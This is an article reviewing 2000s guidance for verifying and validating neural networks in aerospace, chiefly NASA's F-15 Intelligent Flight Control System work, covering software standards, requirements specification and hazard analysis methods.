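# Verification and validation of neural networks: the guidance and procedures of the 2000s

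## Background: the networks, the test aircraft and the software rules

Verification and validation of neural networks means establishing whether a network is fit for a job in which failure could kill people. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, so an engineer learns little about it by reading its code. In the 2000s NASA and its contractors, with a few groups elsewhere, wrote the first detailed guidance on how to check such programs for aircraft and other high-assurance systems. Most of the guidance came from work on one research aircraft, an F-15 fighter that NASA had modified and used for its Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) programme. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) described how to check the networks this aircraft was to carry, starting with how a single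 neuron works.

### How a network computes and learns

A neuron, or node, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The F-15's first network used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as its activation function. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards +1 or −1 for large positive or negative weighted sums. For example, a neuron with inputs of 0.5 and −1 and weights of 2 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of 0.5 and an output of about 0.46. The nonlinearity is essential because layers of purely linear neurons are equivalent to a single linear formula. With a nonlinear activation function, a large enough network can in principle approximate any continuous function. In a feedforward network, signals run one way, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs,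 and the same inputs always give the same outputs as long as the weights don't change.

To train a network, engineers assemble a training set, which pairs input values with the outputs they want. They measure the network's error on this set, usually as the average of the squared differences between wanted and actual outputs. A training algorithm then changes the network's weights to reduce the error. The simplest, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It stops when the error falls below a chosen value or after a chosen number of rounds. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that every small change makes worse even though a better set exists.

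A network with many weights can have a small error on the training set and still be inaccurate between the training points. Engineers therefore run the finished network on a separate test set, which is not used to adjust the weights. Mackall and colleagues expected the errors on the two sets to be comparable.

### Frozen networks and networks that learn in flight

The F-15 carried two kinds of neural network, and the difference between them matters throughout the guidance. One kind was pre-trained: engineers trained it on wind-tunnel data and froze its weights before use. It supplied stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to a change such as a control deflection. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes it as in effect a table lookup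 that replaced the many tables of a flight simulator and used relatively little memory. Because a pre-trained network doesn't change in use, an engineer can work out beforehand what it should produce for a given input and compare that with its actual output.

The weights or structure of an online-learning network change during operation. Mackall and colleagues added that such a network learns "without a teacher", but this description fits the F-15 poorly, because both designs received a signal that indicated what to correct. The changing weights are what matter for assurance, because a test result describes the network only as it was at the time of the test.

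The first of the two learning designs was the Dynamic Cell Structure. Each node is a point that stands for a region of the surface the network has to represent, and edges join neighbouring nodes. Given an input, the network finds the closest node and returns its value. Learning shifts the nodes towards the incoming data and strengthens the edges between nodes that respond together, while unused edges decay and disappear. The network can also grow, and according to a notice in Tech Briefs, NASA's program added nodes based on accumulated error.

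The later design, the Sigma-Pi network, keeps a fixed structure and changes only its weights. The name comes from the Greek letters that mathematicians use for sums and products: the network multiplies its inputs together in various combinations, multiplies each result by a weight and adds everything up. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, gave the rule by which the weights W change at each time step:

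ΔW = −G (U B + L |U| W) Δt

Here U is an error signal computed from the difference between the desired and actual motion, B contains the combined inputs, and G is the learning rate. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero, which keeps them from growing without limit. The time step Δt was 0.0125 seconds, so the network could update its weights 80 times a second. A higher learning rate makes the network adapt sooner, but Burken and colleagues warned that too high a rate causes large transients in the output, with weights spiking and sometimes changing sign before they settle.

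### What verification and validation mean

Verification checks that a product meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in its real setting. Mackall and colleagues used the usual shorthand, in which verification means building the product right and validation means building the right product.

Suppose a joiner makes a kitchen cupboard from a drawing. Measuring the cupboard against the drawing is verification. If the door hits the oven once the cupboard is hung, the cupboard fails validation, and more measuring against the drawing would not have revealed the problem.

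Engineers on the F-15 programme built the pre-trained network using aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft flew with round ones. Williams-Hayes recorded that the team realised the mistake only after the 1999 flight tests, in which the aircraft's handling in pitch (nose up and down) had suffered. Comparing the network's outputs with its training database might not have revealed the mistake, because the database itself described a different configuration of the aircraft.

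### Why the F-15 needed a controller that adapts

The aircraft, tail number 837, was a preproduction F-15B with canards, an extra pair of control surfaces mounted ahead of the wing. It was fly-by-wire, with no mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Four redundant computer channels, working in parallel, read the stick and pedals and calculated how far each surface should move.

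A fly-by-wire controller contains assumptions about the aircraft it is flying. The F-15's stabilators, the movable left and right halves of its horizontal tail, provide most of the control in pitch and roll. They move together to raise or lower the nose, and in opposite directions to roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains that if one stabilator freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a significant rolling moment, because only one side of the tail responds. The controller still issues commands that suit an undamaged aircraft.

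Mackall and colleagues justified the research by noting that at least ten aircraft had suffered major failures of the flight control system in the previous thirty years, killing more than 1,100 people. Accounts differ on how badly a conventional controller copes with such failures. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet for the public, described a fixed controller as "virtually worthless" after a major failure. Bosworth, one of the programme's engineers, was more measured in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, writing that a well-designed fixed controller stays stable through a fairly large range of changes and degrades as they become extreme. The case for adaptation therefore rests on extreme changes, where test data are scarce for any kind of controller. NASA imitated failures without damaging the aircraft, using software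 to hold a stabilator at a fixed position or alter the movement of the canards.

### The first generation: learning what has changed

In the first-generation design, the networks gave the controller information about the characteristics of the aircraft it was flying. Williams-Hayes described the data path as follows.

1. Sensors measured speed, altitude, the angles at which the air met the aircraft, and the positions of the control surfaces.
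2. The pre-trained network turned these readings into baseline derivatives, the values that the wind-tunnel data implied for that flight condition.
3. A parameter-identification algorithm estimated the derivatives that the aircraft actually had at that moment, from the way it responded to movements of its surfaces. It subtracted the baseline values and attached to each difference a flag saying whether the estimate had passed a set of confidence tests.
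4. The Dynamic Cell Structure learned the differences whose flags were good and ignored the rest. It stored them by flight condition, so that it could supply a correction again when the aircraft came back to that condition.
5. The controller added the corrections to the baseline and used the result as its model of the aircraft. Ten times a second it recalculated its feedback gains, the factors that convert an error in the aircraft's motion into a movement of the surfaces.

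If a stabilator froze, the pre-trained network would still output the pitching moment for a working tail. Parameter identification would estimate about half that value, the learning network would store the difference, and the controller would command larger movements to compensate.

The estimates in the third step were the weak point. A pilot's inputs often move several surfaces at once, which makes it hard for the algorithm to tell their effects apart. The team cut the number of derivatives it estimated from 26 to 13 and left the rest at their baseline values, which still contained errors. A safety monitor checked the derivatives against known limits and disengaged the experimental system if they strayed too far at once or for too long. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the nozzle data uncorrected and did not retrain the pre-trained network, which gave the learning parts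 a real error to find. In the 2003 flights, however, the system only recorded the corrections and sent them to the ground, and the controller did not use them.

### The second generation: correcting the command

The second-generation design, which NASA began flying in 2006, dropped parameter identification. Its network used the controller's errors to compute a correction, which it added to the control command, without identifying what had changed.

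The pilot's stick movement first went to a reference model, a short set of equations describing how an aircraft with good handling would respond. The controller compared the model's pitch and roll rates with the real ones and worked out the angular acceleration needed to close the gap. It then subtracted the network's correction:

commanded acceleration = controller's demand − network's correction

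A step called dynamic inversion converted the result into surface movements, using simplified equations of motion to calculate the deflection that should produce the desired acceleration. Those equations used constant derivatives for one flight condition. If the real aircraft differed from them, because of damage or because the equations were crude, its motion differed from the reference model's, and the weights changed in response to that difference.

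Pitch, roll and yaw each had a network, with seven, six and ten inputs respectively. For flight, the team simplified the networks by removing the products between inputs, which left little more than weighted sums. Bosworth pointed out that changing the weights of such a network is mathematically equivalent to changing the gains of the controller around it or adding new feedback paths. To limit the learning, the team set a dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors seen in fairly vigorous simulated manoeuvres without failures. The networks did not adapt to errors inside this zone. The team also put fixed limits on the size of the weights.

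Control engineers call the first approach indirect adaptive control and the second direct adaptive control. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022), a review of the field, uses the terms this way, but the 2002 fact sheet reverses them in places. The change from the first approach to the second made checking harder in at least one respect. A derivative is a physical quantity, so an engineer can compare a learned value with wind-tunnel results. No such table of correct values exists for a correction to an acceleration command, which is right only if the aircraft then flies as it should. NASA acknowledged in 2002 that the closer tie between network and controller would require advances in the techniques for qualifying learning systems for flight.

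### The software rules of the time

Civil aviation already had detailed guidance on software. RTCA, an association of American aeronautical organisations from government and industry, issued DO-178B in December 1992. The Federal Aviation Administration drew developers' attention to it a month later in a circular, *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautic, Inc. Document RTCA/DO-178B* (1993). By the time of the F-15 work, DO-178B was the primary means of getting airborne software approved, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). A safety assessment of the whole system sets the software's level, with A the most demanding, and the level determines which objectives the developer has to meet. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design, write code from the design and derive tests from the requirements,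 tracing each requirement to its tests and code. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, because untested code may do something nobody asked for. At level C the tests must run every statement at least once. At level A they must also show that each condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "X or Y" that takes three tests, one with only X true, one with only Y true and one with neither. The method suits software whose behaviour is determined by code that people wrote and that stays the same after approval. A neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic whatever its weights are, and its behaviour depends mostly on those weights.

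IEEE Std 1012 is broader and covers all kinds of software. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers first issued it in 1986, and the edition in force when NASA's later guidance appeared was *IEEE Standard for Software Verification and Validation* (IEEE, 2005). It sorts software into four integrity levels by importance, lists the minimum checking tasks for each level, and prescribes the contents of a verification and validation plan. The tasks include analyses of hazards, security and risk, and they run alongside development from the start so that errors in the requirements are found before anyone writes code from them. According to the standard, the possible combinations of conditions in any software are unlimited, so a project can assemble only "a reasonable body of evidence" from a finite set of tests and analyses. As in DO-178B, the evidence applies to a particular version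 of the software's requirements and code. Later changes come under maintenance, which has its own checking tasks. This process assumes that someone decides to make a change and that there is time to examine it before the software goes back into use. Neither is true when a Sigma-Pi network adjusts its weights in flight.

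## The guidance documents and how they extended software standards

In the mid-1990s, assessors had no established method for checking neural networks in safety-critical systems. The guidance that followed kept the ordinary software life cycle, from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation, and added to each phase what a neural network needed and other software did not. The first attempts came from a British university and a NASA-funded student project. Between 2002 and 2007, NASA and its contractors developed the approach into a guide and two books.

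### British work for assessors

Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, industrial plant and software, commissioned a three-year project from Aston University in Birmingham. Its motive was partly commercial, as it expected safety-related products containing neural networks to appear within a few years and wanted to be the first to offer assessments of them. It could also be liable if a system failed under conditions it had certified the system for.

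Paven's master's thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), reported on the first year. The guidelines had to serve assessors who knew software but were not specialists in neural networks. Paven first wrote rules of good practice for developers and then derived the assessors' guidelines from them. The rules follow the course of a project, from deciding whether a network is the right solution through specification, data, design, training, testing and documentation. A separate heading covers stationarity, meaning whether the process that produced the training data stays the same afterwards.

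Paven tried the guidelines on two case studies, one of them a system for detecting sleep disorders. In *Practical assessment of neural network applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues concluded from these that assessment was practical if the assessor treated a network as a statistical model fitted to data. They also found that the field needed more standardisation and that good development practice had not spread far enough among developers.

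The thesis covers two kinds of feedforward network, the multi-layer perceptron (the type used for the F-15's pre-trained network) and the radial basis function network, whose hidden nodes each respond most strongly to inputs near a particular point. Paven roughly estimated that this scope included 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling and control. Paven left out unsupervised networks, networks with feedback loops, and neural controllers, for which proofs of stability existed only in some special cases. The F-15's pre-trained network would have fallen within these limits because it modelled the aircraft inside a more conventional controller, but the networks that learned in flight would not.

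Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, continued the project for a second year under the same title and with the same limits. Fischer concentrated on whether the noise in the data matched the developer's assumptions, whether one input could have several correct outputs, and whether the data represented the real task. Fischer also asked whether a developer could build a safety case for a network (a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use), and approached this through estimates of the network's failure rate and error bars on its outputs. Unlike Paven's thesis, Fischer's has no case studies, so it offers no evidence of how well the revised guidelines worked in practice. Aston also ran a separate project, *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*, with British Aerospace.

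The British Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, published P. Lisboa's report on the industrial use of safety-related neural networks in 2001. *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* calls the report an extensive review of many areas of use, and says that networks in safety-critical systems had been limited to advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for them. NASA was attempting a more ambitious use on the F-15, where the pre-trained network supplied numbers that the flight controller used directly.

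### Broderick's extension of the NASA standard

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center needed a way to evaluate the F-15's neural flight controller before flying it. With a Dryden grant, Broderick went through NASA's software V&V standard phase by phase in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (1997), noting what still applied and what had to change. At that stage the controller design contained a single pre-trained network.

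Broderick warned that creating training and test data is slow and expensive, so a project has to plan for it in the first phase or risk overrunning its budget and schedule. In the implementation phase, training the network and evaluating the result replace code inspection and unit testing, and the developers hold back about 20 per cent of the data for testing. In the integration phase, engineers run identical test cases on a simulated F-15 and on the real one to compare the outputs.

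The guidance departs most from software standards on maintenance after delivery. Conventional software doesn't change with time or use, but a network that keeps training in operation can become overtrained and brittle. Broderick therefore recommended a maintenance programme like those engineers set up for hardware.

The report is less consistent about how to trace requirements. A verification matrix links each requirement to the test that demonstrates it. Broderick wrote that the usual matrix would not work for a neural network, because engineers cannot break a network down into parts that each meet a requirement. But the plan for the F-15 a few pages later includes one. The framework Dryden received also lacked an acceptance test plan and detailed test procedures, which Broderick left as future work.

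### The NASA guide of June 2002

Two NASA centres, Dryden and Ames, collaborated on the next document. Dale Mackall of Dryden, Stacy Nelson of a consulting company, and Johann Schumann of a computer science institute at Ames wrote it for projects seeking to certify neural networks in aerospace, particularly adaptive flight control systems. They thanked Brian Taylor of the Institute for Software Research, among others, for technical help. Taylor later edited one of the two books and co-wrote the other.

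Mackall and colleagues based their 2002 guidelines on IEEE/EIA 12207, a general standard for software life cycles published in 1998. The NASA standard that Broderick reprinted used "validation" for satisfying the requirements and "verification" for getting each step right, and described the difference as "unimportant except to the theorist". Mackall and colleagues swapped the two words, which brought them closer to ordinary usage.

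The guide adds to the life cycle, starting with the system requirements, which must include a specification of the network. The system architecture must show how the network connects to the rest of the system. The software requirements must state the type of network, the learning algorithm, the inputs and outputs, the acceptable errors and, for a pre-trained network, the training set. Developers decide the structure of the network and the code needed to implement it during the design phases.

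The testing phases check these descriptions in turn. Unit tests cover the network's code, and integration tests cover its connections with other software. Software qualification tests show whether the requirements describe the network in enough detail, and system tests do the same for the architecture and system requirements.

Some of these additions are nearly self-evident, such as the statement that the coding phase must contain the network's code. Listing the training set among the requirements is a more substantial change, because it lets reviewers examine the data before anyone trains the network.

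### Seven kinds of verification

IEEE/EIA 12207 divides verification into seven kinds, and Mackall and colleagues considered what each would involve for an adaptive system. The table gives one addition for each.

| Kind | What engineers check in any software | An addition for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier can meet the requirements, and the contract sets criteria for acceptance | Vendors of adaptive systems and outside specialists in them must meet the same terms |
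| Process | The planning is adequate and the staff have the right training | The team includes neural network experts and V&V engineers with experience of safety-critical systems |
| Requirements | The requirements are feasible, consistent and testable | The specification says when training stops, for example at a given error or after a given number of rounds |
| Design | The design is correct and follows from the requirements | The network has enough weights to learn its task, but not so many that it performs poorly on new data |
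| Code | The code is correct and traces back to the design | Tracking tools can store graphs of the network's behaviour as evidence, along with software to view them |
| Integration | The components work with one another and with the hardware | Data from parameter identification have the same form as the pre-trained network's data |
| Documentation | The documents are complete, consistent and on time | Peers review any special documents on the network for technical accuracy |

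Design verification takes up about nine of the fourteen pages on verification, and much of that material covers mathematical checks on the network and its training. The section on contract verification has only one sentence on adaptive systems. This emphasis is sensible because a network with a poor training set or too many weights can give wrong answers even when its software runs without fault.

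One requirements check applies to networks reused from an earlier project, as in the F-15 programme. Engineers verify that loading the network into the new system has not altered its weights and that the new version matches the old. Inspecting the code alone could miss an altered weight. However, a match shows only that the copy is accurate, so the F-15's network would have passed despite its error about the engine nozzles.

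The guide differs from Broderick on whether white-box testing applies to neural networks. In white-box testing, engineers choose inputs that exercise particular paths through the code, whereas in black-box testing they choose inputs from the requirements and look only at the outputs. Broderick held that white-box testing does not apply, because the code supplies only a structure and engineers cannot test the system until they have trained it. Mackall and colleagues replied in effect that NASA researchers had divided the network code into modules, which engineers could test with the usual white-box methods.

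The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Mackall and colleagues applied code verification only to the software, not to the training. White-box tests can find a faulty multiplication or a missing limit, but they reveal little about whether the weights are right.

The integration check in the table addresses a fault that testing each component separately would not find. If parameter identification and the pre-trained network supply data in different forms, the system compares the aircraft's measured behaviour with the wrong model and can produce incorrect coefficients.

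Mackall and colleagues also suggested that a project might need its own verification tools, such as a network simulator, built by people independent of the main developers. They kept the usual counts of tests, hours and defects and added five measures for networks: learning time, response time, accuracy, repeatability and robustness to failures. They set no general target values for these, so each project has to decide what is good enough.

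### What the 2002 guide left out

The guide's main limit, which Mackall and colleagues state in its opening pages, is that it does not comprehensively cover the V&V of online-learning networks. It concentrates on pre-trained networks, and the sample specification in an appendix describes the F-15's pre-trained network. The guide includes what they then knew about one online-learning network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, but NASA was still looking for V&V techniques that would suit online-learning networks.

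The guide recommends four validation activities for the Dynamic Cell Structure: comparing one version of the network with others, inspecting graphs of its output, applying white-box tests to each module, and examining the whole boundary of each region that a node represents, where the network switches from one node's value to another's. The guide also says that online-learning networks must be validated against limits set in the requirements, such as a maximum time or number of cycles to learn. Meeting a limit on learning time shows that the network adapts soon enough, but an engineer would need other evidence that what it learns is safe to use.

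### Independent verification and validation

Independent V&V is done by an organisation that neither develops nor buys the software and should have no stake in its success. According to Mackall and colleagues, this organisation repeats the V&V work step by step through the life cycle, except for informal testing, which developers do for themselves to find errors. The official acceptance test may then take place only once, conducted by the independent organisation after the developers have demonstrated that the software is ready.

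For a neural network, step-by-step duplication requires the independent organisation to examine the training set, the learning algorithm and the stopping rule, as well as read and test the code again, because the guide places those three items under requirements verification. The organisation can then question the developers' choice of data. A test set drawn from the same source might not expose problems with that choice.

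Mackall and colleagues summarised a draft NASA procedure that required independent V&V for every manned mission and for any mission or programme costing more than $100 million. They included the rule because it could affect a project's budget. Five years earlier, Broderick had proposed a more general test, in which the need for independent V&V grows with a system's complexity, its likely effect on human safety and its effect on other systems. A cheap but dangerous unmanned system could meet neither of the draft procedure's criteria and still need independent V&V under Broderick's test.

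### The 2003 survey and the two books

NASA, which had a facility devoted to independent V&V, contracted the Institute for Scientific Research to study neural networks and produce a comprehensive guide to the V&V of adaptive systems. Taylor and other researchers began by reviewing existing methods.

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, surveyed research in progress and assessed how well it fitted traditional V&V. They considered the usual practice of training a network and then testing it on similar data adequate in most cases, but insufficient for complex safety-critical or mission-critical systems such as adaptive flight controllers, autonomous agents for mission control and nuclear reactor controllers. Several experimental methods were emerging, but none had become dominant. They added that traditional assurance methods fail to account for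 systems that change after deployment, the same gap found in the 2002 guide.

The first book presented some of the more promising methods. Taylor (2006), in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, brought together ten chapters:

1. Background of the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks
2. Augmentation of Current Verification and Validation Practices
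3. Risk and Hazard Analysis for Neural Network Systems
4. Validation of Neural Networks Via Taxonomic Evaluation
5. Stability Properties of Neural Networks
6. Neural Network Verification
7. Neural Network Visualization Techniques
8. Rule Extraction as a Formal Method
9. Automated Test Generation for Testing Neural Network Systems
10. Run-Time Assessment of Neural Network Control Systems

The second chapter of Taylor's volume continues the approach of Broderick and the 2002 guide, and most of the others deal with particular techniques. The last chapter covers run-time assessment, which extends the checking into operation. The publisher describes the volume as the result of the first steps in the research and promises a comprehensive guide aligned with the IEEE standard for software V&V.

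That guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), drew on more than five years of research and development for NASA. Laura Pullum was a research scientist at Lockheed Martin, and Marjorie Darrah worked for a technology foundation in West Virginia. Taylor had worked on the development and flight qualification of intelligent flight control systems.

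The book by Pullum and colleagues, about 130 pages long, supplements the 1998 edition of IEEE Std 1012 and includes a short chapter on later changes to the standard. A practitioner can look up a task in the standard and find the corresponding advice on neural networks in the book. Pullum and colleagues based specific tasks and recommendations on a case study of a neural network. They organised the guidance under the processes of management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance. The 2002 guide's list of life-cycle additions ended with system qualification testing, so it did not extend to operation and maintenance.

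A preceding chapter covers thirteen areas that need attention in adaptive systems, including hazard analysis, stability, training sets, monitors for use in operation, and configuration management of a network's training and design. Ordinary configuration management records which version of the code is in use. For a trained network, the record also needs to include the data and settings used to produce the weights.

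Pullum later took the same general approach in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article for a systems engineering reference work. Pullum treats the part of a system that contains AI as a subsystem, which engineers check along with its interfaces as they would any other. The definitions of verification and validation stay the same, but the methods for conventional software are no longer enough.

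## Writing requirements and analysing hazards

Requirements for ordinary software describe what the program must do, and programmers write code to match. With a neural network, much of that description is in the training data. If two developers receive the same requirement, such as estimating the pitching moment from a stabilator movement, but choose different data, stop training at different points or use different numbers of neurons, their networks will behave differently. The requirements therefore have to specify those choices as well as the task.

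### What the requirements have to fix

Mackall and colleagues told reviewers what to check for each choice. The requirements for the training set must state the number, type and range of its parameters, and must include everything that affects the network's performance. For a landing aircraft, Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), altitude and angle of attack are obvious candidates, but flap setting and landing gear position matter too. A network trained without flap setting as an input gives the same answer whether the flaps are up or down. The amount of data must also suit the number of weights.

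The learning algorithm and the stopping rule usually depend on the mean squared error. Mackall and colleagues warned that a low mean error does not show that the network has learned the whole flight envelope, since averaging can mask a large error in one corner. They wanted additional performance criteria for flight-critical uses. They also wanted an error range for each stability coefficient and, for networks that adapt, a check on any proof of stability.

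The network's structure is harder to specify in advance. Developers usually choose it by watching how the error falls during training and then adding or removing neurons. The team can specify the type of network at the start, but it has to add the final size to the requirements later.

### The sample specification for the F-15

The 2002 guide's appendix contains a specification for the F-15's pre-trained network. It covers an experimental aircraft in a limited part of its flight envelope, away from take-off and landing. Mackall and colleagues noted that the specification supplied only some of the information needed for software in their strictest class, which is for manned flight vehicles.

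The network has eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle, and the deflections of the stabilators, canards, rudders and ailerons. It is a collection of small networks, each using three to five of these inputs. The one for the pitching moment caused by pitch rate, for example, uses only Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. This split makes testing easier because an engineer has fewer combinations of inputs to cover for each output.

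The training data cover altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. Before an input reaches the network, the software resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, so at Mach 1.7 the network receives 1.6. The upper limit on angle of attack is 20 degrees when the aircraft is at or below Mach 0.85 or at or above 25,000 feet, and 14 degrees otherwise.

Resetting the inputs keeps the network from extrapolating beyond its data, but the controller then receives derivatives for a flight condition the aircraft is not in. The specification doesn't require a warning when this happens. For example, the canards can deflect to +15 degrees, but the training data stop at +5 because the aircraft's normal control schedule never moves them further. That reasoning holds for a working canard, but the system is meant to cope with failures, and if a canard failed at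 +12 degrees, the network would treat it as being at +5.

The table lists some of the main requirements and whether an engineer could test them as written.

| Requirement | Testable as written? |
|---|---|
| Run at about 40 Hz on the aircraft's processor | Yes, by timing it, although "approximately" leaves the pass mark open |
| Use less than 512 KB of permanent memory and 256 KB of working memory | Yes, by measurement |
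| Reset out-of-range inputs to the nearest limit | Yes, by supplying values beyond each limit |
| Keep the maximum error below about 15% of the variable's range | Yes at the test points, but a larger error could lie between them |
| Keep the root-mean-square error below about 5% of the range | Yes, but a later passage has "average" instead |
| Have a mean squared error "appropriate for the derivative range" | No, because no figure defines "appropriate" |
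| Generate "sufficient" derivatives for the other flight software | Only with a list of what that software needs |
| Be "accurate enough to ensure vehicle stability" | Not by testing the network alone |

A network can pass or fail depending on whether the requirement limits its average error or its root-mean-square error. Suppose eight of ten test points have errors of 1 per cent and two have errors of 14 per cent. The average error is 3.6 per cent, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 6.3 per cent. If the limit lies between these two values, the network passes on average error but fails on root-mean-square error.

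Measuring errors against a variable's range also hides how serious they are for small values. For example, a derivative might vary between −1.1 and −0.1 over the flight envelope. Its range is 1.0, so the specification permits an error of 0.15, and a true value of −0.1 could come out as +0.05. If this derivative relates pitching moment to angle of attack, its sign shows whether the aircraft tends to return to its original attitude (negative) or pitch further away (positive). The network could therefore meet its requirement and still give the controller the wrong sign.

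The stability requirement needs a test of the whole control system. The sample specification partly provides one. Engineers double and halve three of the main derivatives and check that the aircraft still handles acceptably and keeps its stability margins. A pass would show that the controller tolerates large errors in those three. Elsewhere in the guide, Mackall and colleagues suggested setting the error limit a better way, by finding how much error the controller can tolerate and deriving the network's maximum error from that. They advised particular care near the speed of sound, where the controller's gains can change rapidly and must be more accurate, but the sample specification has the same 15 per cent limit everywhere.

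The guide gives three counts that refer to different things. In flight tests, the network approximated 26 stability coefficients and control derivatives. There were 34 training sets, which matches the number of small networks in the description of the inputs. The specification calls for 44 output values, two of which are commanded deflections for the canards and stabilators, not derivatives. The guide doesn't explain how 34 networks produce 44 outputs, or why the flight tests used 26 coefficients. A tester would have to settle this first, because the error limits apply to every derivative.

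The record has other gaps. The developers trained some of the small networks on a reduced range of angles of attack because those networks had large errors or grew too big, but according to a note in the specification, no data exist on which networks these were. Most of the requirements also have empty brackets after the word "shall", apparently meant for an identifying number. Without these numbers, it is difficult to link each requirement to the test that demonstrates it.

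### Failure modes and fault trees

Even a complete specification covers only what its writers thought of. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and looks for ways the system could cause it. A hazard is a potentially dangerous situation, such as an aircraft whose controller is using the wrong model.

Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the parts of a system. Engineers list each part, the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the system, and what would detect or prevent it. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, describes a version in which the team then rates each failure for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to set priorities. The product can be misleading. On the usual ten-point scales, a failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40 and ranks below one rated 4, 4 and 4, which scores 64, even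 though the first could destroy the aircraft.

An analysis of the F-15's networks might include these four entries.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Detection or prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Corruption when loading the network | Wrong derivatives, possibly across the whole flight envelope | Compare the loaded weights with the released copy |
| Missing training data | Nobody included the landing configuration | A plausible but wrong derivative | Review the data against every planned flight condition |
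| Input outside the trained range | A canard jams beyond +5 degrees | Derivatives for a different condition, with no warning | Raise a flag whenever the software resets an input |
| Adaptation too slow | The learning rate is too low | The controller keeps using a model of the undamaged aircraft | Set a maximum learning time and test it |

The first entry shows where the method fits a network badly. A valve in a hydraulic system has a known function and a few known ways to fail, but a single weight has no function that an engineer can name. Mackall and colleagues noted that, with tanh-type activation functions, changing one weight may alter the response over the entire input space. An analysis with a row for each weight would be very long, and most rows would record only that some outputs are wrong by an unknown amount.

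Engineers can avoid this by analysing functions instead of parts. Kurd and Kelly, of the University of York, described two such techniques in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*. In function failure analysis, engineers consider what happens if the system fails to provide a function or provides it incorrectly. In the software version of a hazard and operability study, they use a list of guide words to find deviations they had not considered. For the F-15, an analyst could apply words such as "none", "late" and "too large" to each derivative without knowing what any weight does.

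Another option is to analyse the steps that produced the network. Schmitt and colleagues divided the development of a machine-learning model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and listed failures and remedies for each. If the team collects too little data, for example, the remedy is to sample a wide variety of situations, including rare events. This analysis catches missing training data more readily than a study of the finished network would. It helps little with slow adaptation, because its remedy for models that learn wrongly in operation is to stop them learning there. Schmitt and colleagues left a worked example for a later publication, so how much the method finds in practice is still unknown.

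Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), it starts from an undesired "top level event" and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For the first-generation F-15 system, the top event could be that the controller flies the aircraft with a dangerously wrong derivative. For that to happen, the networks must supply the wrong value and the safety monitor must fail to disengage the system in time. Any of the four failures in the table could cause the networks to supply the wrong value.

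If the two events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the network gives a wrong derivative on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one case in 100, one flight in 100,000 is dangerous. For a network, both the first probability and the independence are doubtful. A frozen network gives the same wrong answer every time it receives certain inputs, rather than failing at random or wearing out, so its probability of failure depends on how often the aircraft meets those inputs, which may be unknown. The events may also be dependent. If engineers set the monitor's limits using the same wind-tunnel data that trained the network, an error in the data, like the one about the engine nozzles, could make both fail. The tree can still expose such a shared cause, even when its probabilities are guesses.

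In their chapter on risk and hazard analysis in Taylor's 2006 volume, Pullum and Taylor wrote that engineers needed guidance on risk assessment for the special characteristics of neural networks, and that none was available. General frameworks existed for estimating software risk, but they were not specific to neural networks and in some instances did not apply to them, so four years after the 2002 guide, engineers still had to adapt methods designed for other systems. The chapter offered several possible techniques and some places to start looking for hazards, but Pullum and Taylor acknowledged that it would not suit every safety-critical network.

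### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

Kurd and Kelly approached the problem by asking what a safety case for a network would have to show. They drew their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main claim down into smaller claims that each need evidence. The main claim is that the network is acceptably safe to perform its function in a safety-critical setting. Four criteria support it:

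- The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is correct. It may cover only part of the intended function.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns. New learning must not spoil an output that was previously valid.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly considered this criterion optional, depending on the application.
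- It does not create hazardous outputs, meaning outputs outside a specified set or the target function, whatever the state of the inputs.

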